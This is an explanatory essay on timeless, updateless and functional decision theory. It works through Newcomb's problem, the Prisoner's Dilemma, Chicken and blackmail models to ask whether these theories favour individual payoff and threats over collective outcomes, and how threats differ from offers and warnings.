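# Why Timeless Decision Theory May Prioritise Individual Winning over Collective Outcomes

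## What does it mean for a decision theory to win?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began to describe publicly in 2009. Decision theorists, who include philosophers, economists and mathematicians, try to work out what an agent should do given what it wants and believes. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a government or a computer program. TDT has two close successors, updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). All three deal with situations in which others can predict how an agent will decide, and their defenders judge a way of deciding by how well it serves the agent's own aims in those situations.

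In TDT's best-known result, two similar agents who would betray each other under the standard theory cooperate instead. Critics reply that the same reasoning can favour an agent who commits to threats, at the expense of others and sometimes of everyone. Assessing that criticism requires some knowledge of how the theories work and what their defenders mean by "winning".

### Utility and expected utility

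Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. For an agent who values money in proportion to its amount, a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $50 has an expected utility of 5, so it is worth buying at $4 but not at $6. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it might face, such as "take an umbrella if the sky is grey, and otherwise leave it at home".

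Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that a rational agent maximises expected utility. The quarrel is over what it means for an outcome to be probable *given* an act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the shared formula roughly like this:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. U(o) is the utility of o, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability that o would occur if the agent did a. The theories differ in how they interpret the hooked arrow. To compare its options, an agent has to imagine worlds in which it does things it will not in fact do, and there is more than one way to construct those worlds.

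Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent uses ordinary conditional probability to judge how likely each outcome would be if it learned that it had done a given act, and picks the act that would be the best news. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. It imagines changing the act and whatever the act causes, while holding the rest of the world fixed.

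The outcome we would expect on learning that an agent took an action is usually the outcome she would get by taking it. Yudkowsky and Soares show how the two can differ with an agent who may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If she picked up the $1, she probably had a good reason (perhaps a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000). It doesn't follow that she would gain by picking it up, and ordinarily she would be $99 worse off.

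### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969, divides decision theorists. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She has already made her prediction and left. Dollars represent utility.

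An EDT agent does these sums:

- Opaque box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

It takes only the opaque box. A CDT agent starts from the fact that nothing it does now can change what is in that box. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the CDT agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she nearly always leaves the opaque box empty for such an agent. CDT agents therefore average $11,000, while agents who take one box average $990,000.

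EDT agents lose in other problems, however. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99 times in 100, a fatal cancer. Smoking is a pleasure worth $1,000 and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains, because having smoked would be evidence that it had the lesion. It gives up the $1,000 without lowering its risk of cancer, while a CDT agent smokes. Agents that follow some refined versions of EDT also smoke, but they then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

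### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the payoffs below, with the agent's own payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

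The players meet once and cannot communicate. They are also identical deterministic programs, and both know it.

A CDT agent reasons that it cannot causally affect the copy's choice. It assigns a probability p to the copy cooperating and keeps p fixed while it compares its own options. Cooperating is worth 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is 2p. Defecting is worth 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p), which is 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of p, so the agent defects. The copy does the same calculation and defects too, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have received if both had cooperated.

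Soares and Fallenstein argue that the mistake is holding p fixed. Two identical programs with identical inputs cannot act differently, so the outcomes in the table where one cooperates and the other defects are impossible. The CDT agent still includes them in its calculation. The philosopher David Lewis had argued in 1979 that this game is a version of Newcomb's problem, with the copy as the predictor.

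Yudkowsky's remedy was to change what the agent imagines itself to be choosing. His one-sentence version, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), is to choose "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", wherever anyone runs or simulates that computation. He illustrates this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both working out 123 × 456. A person might know exactly how both machines work and still not know the answer. Once she sees 56,088 on the Martian display, she knows what the Venusian one shows, sooner than light could have travelled between them. Neither calculator has affected the other, but both displays depend on the same fact of arithmetic, and Yudkowsky proposes representing that fact separately in the agent's model of the world.

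Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The TDT agent draws a graph of what depends on what. It does not yet know what its own decision procedure will output, so it adds a point, or node, to the graph for that unknown output. It draws arrows from this node to its own act and to every other place where the same procedure runs, including the copy. Then it sets a value and traces what follows, much as a CDT agent would, but it sets the value of the new node instead of its own physical act. If the node is set to "cooperate", both players cooperate and the agent gets 2. If it is set to "defect", both defect and the agent gets 1, so the agent cooperates.

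The TDT agent still cooperates only when doing so gives it a higher expected payoff. Suppose the other player reasons only roughly as the agent does, and matches its choice with probability q. With these payoffs, cooperating yields 2q on average and defecting yields 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better only when q is above three quarters. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent who matches 90% of the time, in which case cooperating yields 1.8 and defecting 1.2. If the opponent's reasoning has nothing to do with the agent's, the old argument for defecting applies in full, as Altair points out. A TDT agent also defects against a player who it knows will cooperate no matter what.

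Yudkowsky conceded a larger gap from the start. *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (Yudkowsky, 2009) restricted the theory to cases where the other party's decision is a function of the agent's own choice, either because the problem stipulates it or because the two players are in mirror-image positions. When the positions differ, and each player wants its choice to depend on how the other's choice depends on its own, the reasoning runs into an infinite regress that he did not know how to stop. Threats mostly arise between parties whose positions differ, so the argument for cooperating with a copy doesn't by itself extend to threats.

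### Why Yudkowsky wanted a new theory

Yudkowsky doubted that two rational agents who know each other to be rational must defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and he found it odd to call a way of thinking rational when it reliably produces the outcome both like less. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he criticises philosophers for accepting that rational agents defect and then inventing a separate notion of "social rationality" to fix this. He would rather find out which agents end up with the money and work out how to do the same systematically. LessWrong, the web forum where most of this discussion took place, summarises his *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) with the slogan "Rationalists should win", meaning that a ritual of thought should be changed if it keeps giving bad results.

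Yudkowsky's other reason came from artificial intelligence. He wanted a theory that its own followers would not want to abandon, and a program that could rewrite its own code and expected to meet problems like these would abandon CDT. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that is about to be copied and will then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Before the copying, it calculates that rewriting itself to cooperate will raise its payoff from 1 to 2, because the copy will inherit the change, so it rewrites itself. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it declines, because rewriting itself would no longer *cause* the copy to change. It makes the opposite choice even though its preferences are the same.

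### Parfit's Hitchhiker, and a coin that has already landed

Both standard theories fare badly in a story that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can spot a lie with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares put the cost of being left behind at $1,000,000.

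Once in the city, a CDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent doesn't either, because it already has the lift and being $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. If the driver is 99% accurate for both honest and dishonest passengers, the expected cost is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990, for an agent who will pay and $990,000 for one who won't. Yudkowsky counts this among the problems that TDT solves. A TDT agent pays because the driver's forecast depends on the same computation that later determines whether the agent pays.

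He had no such answer to the puzzle now called counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, had devised. Omega, an imaginary being who predicts people reliably and is honest about the terms, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $1,000. On tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if Omega predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has come up heads. Should the agent pay?

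Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000, or $499,500, while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $1,000 and brings in nothing. Yudkowsky thought paying was obviously right, because an agent expecting many such offers would turn itself into one that pays. But a TDT agent that has seen the coin has updated its beliefs and no longer counts the million. Yudkowsky could argue informally for paying, but he had no general rule that produced that answer.

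Wei Dai, a computer engineer, supplied one less than a month later. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes the agent as a program that takes its memories and observations as input and returns a decision. The world is a larger program that runs the agent inside it. When the agent observes something, it considers how all the worlds it cares about, including those the observation rules out, would go if it returned a given output on that input.

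In Dai's worked version, the agent starts with $100, Omega asks for $100 on heads, and the prize on tails is $10,000. If the agent's program outputs "pay" on seeing heads, the agent ends with $0 in the heads world and, provided Omega predicts correctly, $10,100 in the tails world, an average of $5,050. If the program outputs "refuse", the agent ends with $100 in both worlds. The program therefore chooses to pay, even after seeing that the coin landed heads.

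This became updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Soares and Fallenstein identify two ideas in it. The first, from TDT, is that the agent should reason as if it were fixing the output of an algorithm and not just one physical act. The second, added by Dai, is that the agent should choose among whole policies without first updating on what it has seen. The coin case shows the drawback. An agent who pays does well ex ante, judged by what it believed when choosing the policy, but ex post, judged by how things turned out, it has thrown away $1,000, and it knows this when it pays.

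Functional decision theory (FDT) is the most developed version. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function gives the best result. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal statement, a CDT agent intervenes on a variable for its act, while an FDT agent intervenes on a variable for the output of its decision function, given its beliefs and observations. Everything that depends on the function then changes too, including other people's accurate predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form that chooses among policies, as Dai's theory does.

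An FDT agent needs a model of which facts in the world depend on its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has a general method for building one, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The textbook cases avoid this problem by stipulating that the other player is a copy, or that the predictor is right 99% of the time, so they show only how an FDT agent acts once it has the model.

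### Winning, and what counts as a fair problem

The LessWrong wiki article *Timeless decision theory* defines winning as agents achieving the ends they desire, rather than behaving in a way that people would intuitively label rational. Yudkowsky and Soares measure winning by comparing the average utility that agents following different theories can expect when they face the same problem repeatedly. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers can expect $990,000 by this measure, compared with $11,000 for two-boxers.

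By a standard like this, a bad decision rule can win if the contest is rigged in its favor. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who always picks the act that comes first alphabetically. The rule is silly, but its followers would get rich if a reliable predictor rewarded only them and punished everyone else. Defenders of CDT such as James Joyce make a similar argument about Newcomb's problem. They say that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that rational people should not be faulted for ending up poorer.

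Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem is unfair if it directly rewards or punishes agents for how they decide, but they deny that Newcomb's problem does so. The predictor fills the box according to what she expects the agent to take, regardless of how the agent reaches that decision. An agent can therefore get the million by predictably taking one box, whatever its decision theory. In a fair problem, the payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do, not on the name or inner workings of its theory.

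A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a contest in which people submit programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The TDT players expect to meet a TDT program half the time and a CDT program half the time. They cooperate because cooperating averages 2.5 and defecting scores 1. Someone who submits a CDT program therefore scores 6 against them, while someone who submits a TDT program scores 5. Yudkowsky replied that the case might fall outside the class of problems TDT was meant for, because the TDT players were responding to how the other program decides and not simply to what it does. His reply is consistent with his definition, but it means that TDT's claim to win holds only within that class, and agents who can inspect one another's reasoning may well face problems outside it.

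Many philosophers reject the standard, or at least the verdicts that go with it. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a journal referee's published report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, is one example. Thought experiments alone can't settle whether followers of these theories would in fact do better.

### Whose utility?

"Individual winning" need not be selfish. Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) argues that the usual story of two prisoners is misleading because most of us do care somewhat about a confederate who would sit in jail on our account. If so, the years in prison aren't our utilities. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson makes the textbook point that the entries in a payoff table are supposed to sum up everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player. Another commenter infers that if both players gave each other's gains exactly the same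 weight as their own, they would rank every outcome alike and there would be no dilemma.

Yudkowsky's own example shows that a player can face a Prisoner's Dilemma without being selfish. Humanity is trying to save billions of people from a fatal disease, and the other player is a machine that wants only paperclips. Both need the same scarce substance. If both cooperate, two billion people live and the machine gets two paperclips. If both defect, one billion people live and the machine gets one paperclip. If only the humans defect, three billion people live and the machine gets nothing. If only the machine defects, nobody is saved and the machine gets three paperclips.

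So "individual" means "by this agent's aims", whatever they are. A saint and a miser could both follow TDT with different payoffs in the table, because the payoffs are inputs to the theory. Soares and Fallenstein note that their agent doesn't care about its copy's payoff, and cooperates with the copy because it gets 2 rather than 1 by doing so.

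## How can a theory that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma favour individual payoff?

A TDT agent cooperates with its copy because cooperating gets it 2 points instead of 1. It uses the same rule to decide whether to make a threat, and critics think the rule will sometimes tell it to. Their argument has four steps:

1. The theory ranks policies by the agent's own expected utility.
2. Other agents predict the agent's policy and respond to it.
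3. If those agents yield to a firm commitment, the policy of committing to a demand ranks highest.
4. Agents who yield are worse off for it, and when two committed agents meet, both are.

Defenders of the theory can't easily give up the ranking or the prediction, because they need both to explain why an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem or pay the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker. Most of the dispute is over whether others would yield and what kind of loss follows.

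### Ranking by the agent's own utility

Yudkowsky and Soares have their FDT agent cooperate with a twin because she would be "personally better off", and they treat voting the same way. Suppose voting costs an agent $1,000, and she will get $1,000,000 if she and nine others all vote. Ten CDT agents who know one another's theory will stay at home, unless they are already convinced that the rest will vote. Ten FDT agents will vote, each because she knows that the others reason as she does, and "not out of altruism".

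*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) has the agent choose whichever output gives the universe the highest expected utility. The utility function is the agent's own, so maximising it does not necessarily serve the public good.

*Decision theory paradox* (2011), by the LessWrong contributor orthonormal, describes a three-player game in which the agent's payoff can conflict with the group's. Each player either takes 2 points or gives 3 points to each of the other two. The points represent offspring, and each player cares only about the number of its own. Three TDT players all give, and they get 6 each. A TDT player who meets two players that always take will also take, and all three get 2. If it gave instead, it would get nothing and the others would get 5 each, raising the total from 6 to 10. The TDT player takes because giving would reduce its own payoff by 2, even though the group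 would gain 4.

TDT also doesn't try to outscore other players. When two TDT players meet one that always takes, the two still give, because each of them then gets 3 instead of 2, even though the third player gets 8. After many rounds the takers still make up half the population, and orthonormal asked readers why TDT does so badly in what looks like a fair contest. Commenters answered that it doesn't do badly, because the TDT players' goal was to have as many offspring as possible, not to dominate the population, and they had pursued that goal correctly.

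Some critics object to the theory even without considering threats. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, lists cooperating with a twin among the theory's "insane recommendations". The four-step argument assumes that cooperating with a twin is sensible and concerns what else the rule allows.

### Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver can either swerve or dare (drive straight on). Mikhail Samin uses these payoffs in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, with the agent's own first.

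| | Other swerves | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **Agent dares** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In Chicken, a player does better by daring if the other will swerve, but by swerving if the other will dare.

Suppose first that the agent plays against a copy. Since the two must act alike, a TDT agent compares 0 for both swerving with −100 for both daring, and swerves, as does its copy. Their total would be higher if exactly one dared, but they have no way to settle which. Private randomising barely helps. If each dares with probability x, each gets 4x(1 − x) − 100x² on average, which is highest at x = 1/52, where it is about 0.04.

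The two players can solve the problem with a coin they can both see, as long as they can tell which of them is "heads". One dares on heads and the other on tails, so each expects ½ × 5 + ½ × (−1) = 2, which Samin treats as the fair payoff in this game.

Now suppose the agent faces a player who predicts its policy and makes the best reply, rather than a copy of itself. If the agent's policy is always to dare, this player swerves, so the agent gets 5 and the other player gets −1. A rule that ranks policies by the agent's own payoff therefore puts daring above sharing the coin, which gives the agent 2.

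The table below compares the two games. In each row, the other player knows the agent's policy and replies in its own interest. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs come from Soares and Fallenstein.

| Game | Agent's policy | Other's best reply | Agent gets | Other gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Always cooperate | Defect | 0 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Always defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
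| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate only if the other will | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | Always swerve | Dare | −1 | 5 |
| Chicken | Follow the coin if the other will, otherwise dare | Follow the coin | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | Always dare | Swerve | 5 | −1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that others expect to defect loses a point because they defect in return. In Chicken, it gets its way if others expect it to dare. An agent that maximises its own payoff will therefore choose the reciprocal policy in the first game and dare in the second, without any change in how much it cares about others.

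*The Blackmail Equation* (Armstrong, 2010) reports a model in which Yudkowsky himself had used this kind of reasoning. In the model, a baron can reveal his affair with a countess, which would leave each of them 100 worse off. He compares four tactics, assuming that the countess knows his tactic and makes her best reply. If he would keep quiet whatever she did, she would pay nothing. If he would reveal the affair unless she paid, she would pay him 10. That tactic, blackmail, gives him the most of the four, so he chooses it.

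Armstrong adds the condition that the countess must treat the baron's tactic as a fixed fact she can't influence, and two agents can't both be in that position towards each other.

### When does a demand pay?

Committing to dare is a gamble unless everyone yields. If a share y of opponents yields and the rest dare, the policy's average payoff is 5y − 100(1 − y), which exceeds the coin's 2 only if y is above about 97%. If a crash gave the agent −10 instead of −100, the threshold would be 80%. The argument is therefore weaker the more a crash would harm the agent making the demand. Targets could also remove the incentive to threaten them by yielding slightly less often than the threshold.

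The agent also has to make its policy known. According to a commenter on *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, when a commitment raises an updateless agent's expected utility, the agent makes it early in its reasoning, so that even a predictor with little computing power can tell what the agent will do.

CDT agents are no kinder, since one that could bind itself before the other player moved would also bind itself to dare, for the same 5 points. If it can't bind itself, it will swerve once it sees that the other player is daring, so anyone who can predict this can ignore its threats. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents don't need to bind themselves, because they act as they would have precommitted to act. The same reliability that gets the hitchhiker out of the desert would also make an FDT agent's demands believable.

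Many commitments help both players. In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky uses a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen in which one player moves first and the second can then take a larger share. The first player expects this and plays safe, so each gets 2. If the second player can commit to not taking the larger share, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 3. An agent that ranks policies by its own payoff will make this commitment for the same reason that it would commit to dare in Chicken.

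### Two ways for the outcome to be worse

When the threat in Chicken succeeds, the threatener gets 5 and the target gets −1, a total of 4. Sharing the coin gives the same total, because one player again gets 5 and the other −1. Compared with what each player expected from the coin, the threat moves 3 points from the target to the threatener without reducing the total. The result is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that the target could not be made better off without making the threatener worse off.

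If both players dare, the total is −200. Each would have preferred any other outcome in the table, including giving way and getting −1.

People may call either result a bad collective outcome, but for different reasons. The target loses out when a threat succeeds, but the threatener has no reason of its own to object. A clash hurts both players, so both would welcome a way to avoid it. Someone who cared only about the total would not object to the successful threat, and would even prefer it to both players swerving, which yields 0.

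Adding up the points also assumes that a point is worth the same to both players. That might be roughly true if the points were dollars, but utilities don't generally share a scale. We can judge a clash to be bad without this assumption, because each player does worse by its own measure.

Two players can clash even when each has chosen sensibly given its own beliefs. Suppose two different agents each think there is a 99% chance that the other will yield. Each expects 3.95 from committing to dare and 2 from the coin, so both commit and both get −100. Two copies who know they are copies can't make this mistake, because neither could believe that it would commit while the other yielded.

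### Collective action and bargaining

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that people often conflate collective action problems with bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma or the ten voters, all the parties prefer the same alternative outcome but fail to reach it. In a bargaining problem, the parties prefer different Pareto-optimal outcomes and may fight over which to take. Chicken is an example. So is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

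DiGiovanni, who writes about conflict between advanced AI systems, thinks that greater ability helps much more with collective action than with bargaining. In a collective action problem, the parties already agree on the outcome they want and only need a reliable way to reach it. One well-known method is to submit a program that reads the other player's code, cooperates if it is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Even a CDT agent could submit that program. In a bargaining problem, the obstacle is the other party, whose abilities may also be growing.

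Symmetry settles the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies because it rules out the unequal outcomes. That leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. In Chicken, the players disagree over the unequal outcomes because each wants the other to swerve. Symmetry rules these out too, but only if the players are bound to choose alike, and they need a shared coin to recover the 4 points lost when both swerve.

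Most bargainers aren't copies of each other, and an agent that demands 5 from a different sort of agent can't infer that the other will also demand 5. DiGiovanni argues that following the same decision theory doesn't make the two alike enough, because they may still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. An agent may even have a reason to make its reasoning less like the other's. If the other player expects it to dare regardless, and would rather swerve than crash, the agent gets 3 more points by being independent than by sharing the coin.

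This weakens the critics' assumption that others will respond to the agent's policy. A commenter on Samin's essay points out that the threatener and the target seem to face the same choice. Each can let its policy depend on the other's, or fix its policy and leave the other to adapt. If it makes sense for the threatener to fix on "I will dare", it may make equal sense for the target to fix on "I will never yield". The critics therefore need a reason why the target would adapt, and defenders who say that nobody would threaten such a target need a reason why the threatener would.

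DiGiovanni notes that even the Prisoner's Dilemma contains a bargaining problem once the players can randomise. Suppose an agent commits to cooperating with probability 0.6 if the other player cooperates, and to defecting if the other player defects. The other player gets 1.2 on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The agent then averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, more than the 2 it would get from full cooperation. The total falls from 4 to 3.6, so the demand is wasteful even when the other player gives in, although the outcome is still Pareto-optimal.

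Readers of *Decision theory paradox* raised the same possibility in 2011. One expected that TDT agents in unequal positions might not simply cooperate with each other. Another took this to mean that the agent with the stronger bargaining position might extract concessions, or at least that nobody could yet show rigorously that it wouldn't. The first commenter described cooperation in the symmetric case as "basically good old superrationality", the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who know they reason alike should pick whatever is best for all of them to do. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper presents TDT as a formal version of this idea. Mutual cooperation between copies is therefore poor evidence of how TDT agents would treat anyone else.

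### What TDT covered in 2009

In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, Yudkowsky limited TDT to cases where the other player's decision depends only on the agent's own choice, by specification or by symmetry. An infinite regress stopped him elsewhere, and it arises even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent facing a good predictor there wants to cooperate only if the other player's cooperation is conditional on its own. If the other player would cooperate regardless, the agent could defect and get 3. The other player has the same aim, so each has to work out how the other would respond to its own way of responding, and so on without end. Symmetry ends this regress when the players are copies of each other.

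Chicken against a player who always yields falls within these limits, as does Chicken against a copy. In the first case, the problem specifies that the other player swerves if it predicts daring, much as Newcomb's problem specifies what its predictor does, and TDT then tells the agent to dare. Yudkowsky's theory left open a game between two different agents who each hope the other will adapt. Critics are therefore right that TDT supports a threat against a target who is sure to yield, but neither they nor the theory's defenders can tell from it what two unlike TDT agents would do to each other.

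Under the later theories, an agent chooses among whole policies, so it can rank "always dare" directly. It still needs to know how another agent's policy depends on its own. DiGiovanni argues that two updateless agents who both refuse to take account of each other's demands face the game of Chicken again. When a reader asked for a formal version of the theory that could be used to derive Samin's recommended outcomes, another reader recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party, about a year earlier, that this was an open problem.

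A puzzle from Robin Hanson, included in Yudkowsky's 2009 list, shows how little symmetry can settle even when all the agents start in the same position. Ten selfish agents must divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each and leave the other four with nothing. Two of the six then offer the excluded four an eighth each and take a quarter each themselves, so all six gain. But the rest of the original six now have nothing, and two of the agents on an eighth can join them to divide the pie into sixths again.

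Every division is vulnerable to this. The six agents with the smallest shares can vote to seize whatever the other four have and split it equally among themselves, so all six gain. Even if every agent starts with an equal tenth, six of them can raise their shares to a sixth.

The pie stays the same size, so dividing it differently can't make all ten agents better off. They disagree only about who gets what. If all ten had to act alike, they would presumably settle for a tenth each, but any six would do better by acting together against the other four.

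Hanson took the puzzle as a hopeful sign that AIs living under a shared constitution with humans could not conspire to change it and cut the humans out, because any new pact among the AIs would be open to a better offer. Yudkowsky did not intend to rely on this, and wanted a theory that would predict what such agents would do. A commenter noted that cooperative game theorists describe such a game as having an "empty core", meaning that some group can always do better by breaking away from any proposed division, and added that nobody seemed to have a really good solution.

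## What makes a demand a threat rather than an offer, a warning or a deterrent?

Defenders of these theories often advise agents to ignore threats but accept trades. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a LessWrong post, quotes Yudkowsky as writing that an agent gains from being able to respond to mutually beneficial offers, but not from being able to respond to threats. To follow this advice, an agent has to tell the two apart, which is harder than it sounds because a blackmailer and a shopkeeper both name a price and say what will happen if the other person doesn't pay.

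It helps to try each proposed test on the same four demands:

- A baron tells a countess that he will publish their love letters, which would disgrace them both, unless she pays him.
- A lender tells a borrower that it will repossess his house unless he pays what he owes.
- A seller tells a buyer who has offered a low price that she will keep the item unless he pays more.
- A bank announces that it will burn the money in its vault if anyone breaks in.

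Most of us would probably object only to the baron. A good test should explain why.

### Ellsberg's model of coercion

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) treats blackmail and deterrence as the same activity, coercion, and models both with the same game. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept that choice or punish it.

The table shows the four demands as versions of his game, with the speaker's payoff first. The baron's numbers come from Yudkowsky's blackmail model, and the others are illustrative. The lender is owed 100 and could recover 90 by selling the house, which is worth 150 to the borrower. The item is worth 9 to the seller and 1,000 to the buyer, who has offered 500. The vault holds 100, the fire would cause 20 in damage to the building, and the break-in costs the robber 10.

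| Demand | Hearer complies | Hearer refuses, speaker carries it out | Hearer refuses, speaker backs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron: pay 10 or I publish | 10, −10 | −100, −100 | 0, 0 |
| Lender: pay 100 or I take the house | 100, −100 | 90, −150 | 0, 0 |
| Seller: pay 900 or I keep it | 891, 100 | 0, 0 | 491, 500 |
| Bank: stay away or I burn the money | 0, 0 | −120, −10 | −100, 90 |

Ellsberg mainly argues that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out hurts the threatener. Once the countess has refused, the baron gets 0 by dropping the matter and −100 by publishing, so she has reason to think he is bluffing. Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat more believable. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, as the baron would if he gave the letters to a servant with orders to publish. He can stake something that he loses if he backs down. He can leave the victim unsure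 what it would be rational for him to do. Or he can appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was.

He doesn't have to convince her completely. If the countess thinks he will publish with probability p, refusing costs her 100p on average and paying costs her 10, so she does better to pay whenever p is above 10%. *The art of blackmail* (2013), Tim Harford's column about Ellsberg's lecture, describes an old woman who robbed a bank in 1958 by threatening to throw a glass of acid at the teller. Throwing it would only have lengthened her sentence, but robbing a bank that way had already given people reason to doubt her judgement. The teller paid. The police caught her during a second robbery and found that the glass contained tap water.

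Ellsberg's model explains how coercion works, but he didn't design it to distinguish the baron from the bank. Both must make a costly act believable. Thomas Schelling, another economist who studied deterrence, similarly argues in *The Art of Commitment* that how badly carrying out a threat would hurt the threatener need not matter much, as long as the other side believes the threat.

### Parfit's warnings and threats

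In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes warnings from threats. Suppose a speaker says he will do something unless the hearer gives way. He is giving a warning if doing it would leave only the hearer worse off, and making a threat if it would leave them both worse off. To apply the test, we compare the last two columns of the table.

The lender is giving a warning, because repossessing the house gets it 90 and backing down gets it nothing. The baron is making a threat, because he and the countess each lose 100 if he publishes. Both results agree with common sense, but the test also counts the seller's demand as a threat, because by keeping the item she forgoes a profit of 491 and the buyer misses out on a gain of 500. If he had offered only 5, she would have lost 4 by selling, and her refusal would have been a warning. The bank is also making a threat, because the fire adds 20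 to its losses and deprives the robber of his loot.

This would not have troubled Parfit, who didn't think all threats were wicked. He imagines people who can't deceive one another and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats and lets everyone know it. This disposition makes very different threats credible. He might make only defensive threats, to protect himself from aggression. He might refuse to cooperate unless he gets the largest share of the benefits, and the others would give it to him. Or he might enslave them by threatening mutual destruction.

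Parfit's answer to such people is to become a "threat-ignorer", who always ignores threats even when this is worse for him. He tests this policy in a story about two people on an island. His definition creates a problem for the advice to ignore threats, because a robber who ignored threats in Parfit's sense would break into the bank, and a buyer would never offer more than 500.

Under this definition, a violent demand can also count as a warning. Suppose bandits would gain by killing some farmers and taking all their wheat, but offer to leave in peace with half of it. Because the bandits would not be worse off for killing the farmers, their demand is a warning, and farmers who ignore only threats would hand over half their wheat. This gives bandits who would rather not fight a reason to act as if they would enjoy it.

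### Comparing the outcome with a default

Intuitively, the difference between the baron and the seller seems to depend on the hearer's starting position. The countess would rather the baron had never spoken, while the buyer loses nothing he already had if the seller walks away.

*Extortion and trade negotiations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, turns this idea into a set of conditions. The speaker can leave things at a default or make a demand. The demand is extortion if:

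1. The speaker likes the hearer's surrender best of all the outcomes.
2. Surrender is worse for the hearer than the default.
3. Carrying out the threat is worse for the speaker than backing down, and worse than the default.
4. Carrying it out is worse for the hearer than the default.

If the default is that nobody publishes anything, the baron's demand meets all four conditions. The lender's demand fails the third because repossession pays. The seller's demand fails the second and fourth if the default is no sale, because the buyer gains 100 by surrendering and is no worse off if the sale falls through.

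Whether the bank is extorting the robber depends on what we take the default to be. If the default is that nobody robs the bank, a robber who stays away gets the default outcome, so the bank isn't extorting him. If the default is a successful robbery, worth 90 to the robber, the bank meets all four conditions and is extorting him. We reject the second default because we think the robber has no right to the money, but that judgment isn't in the table.

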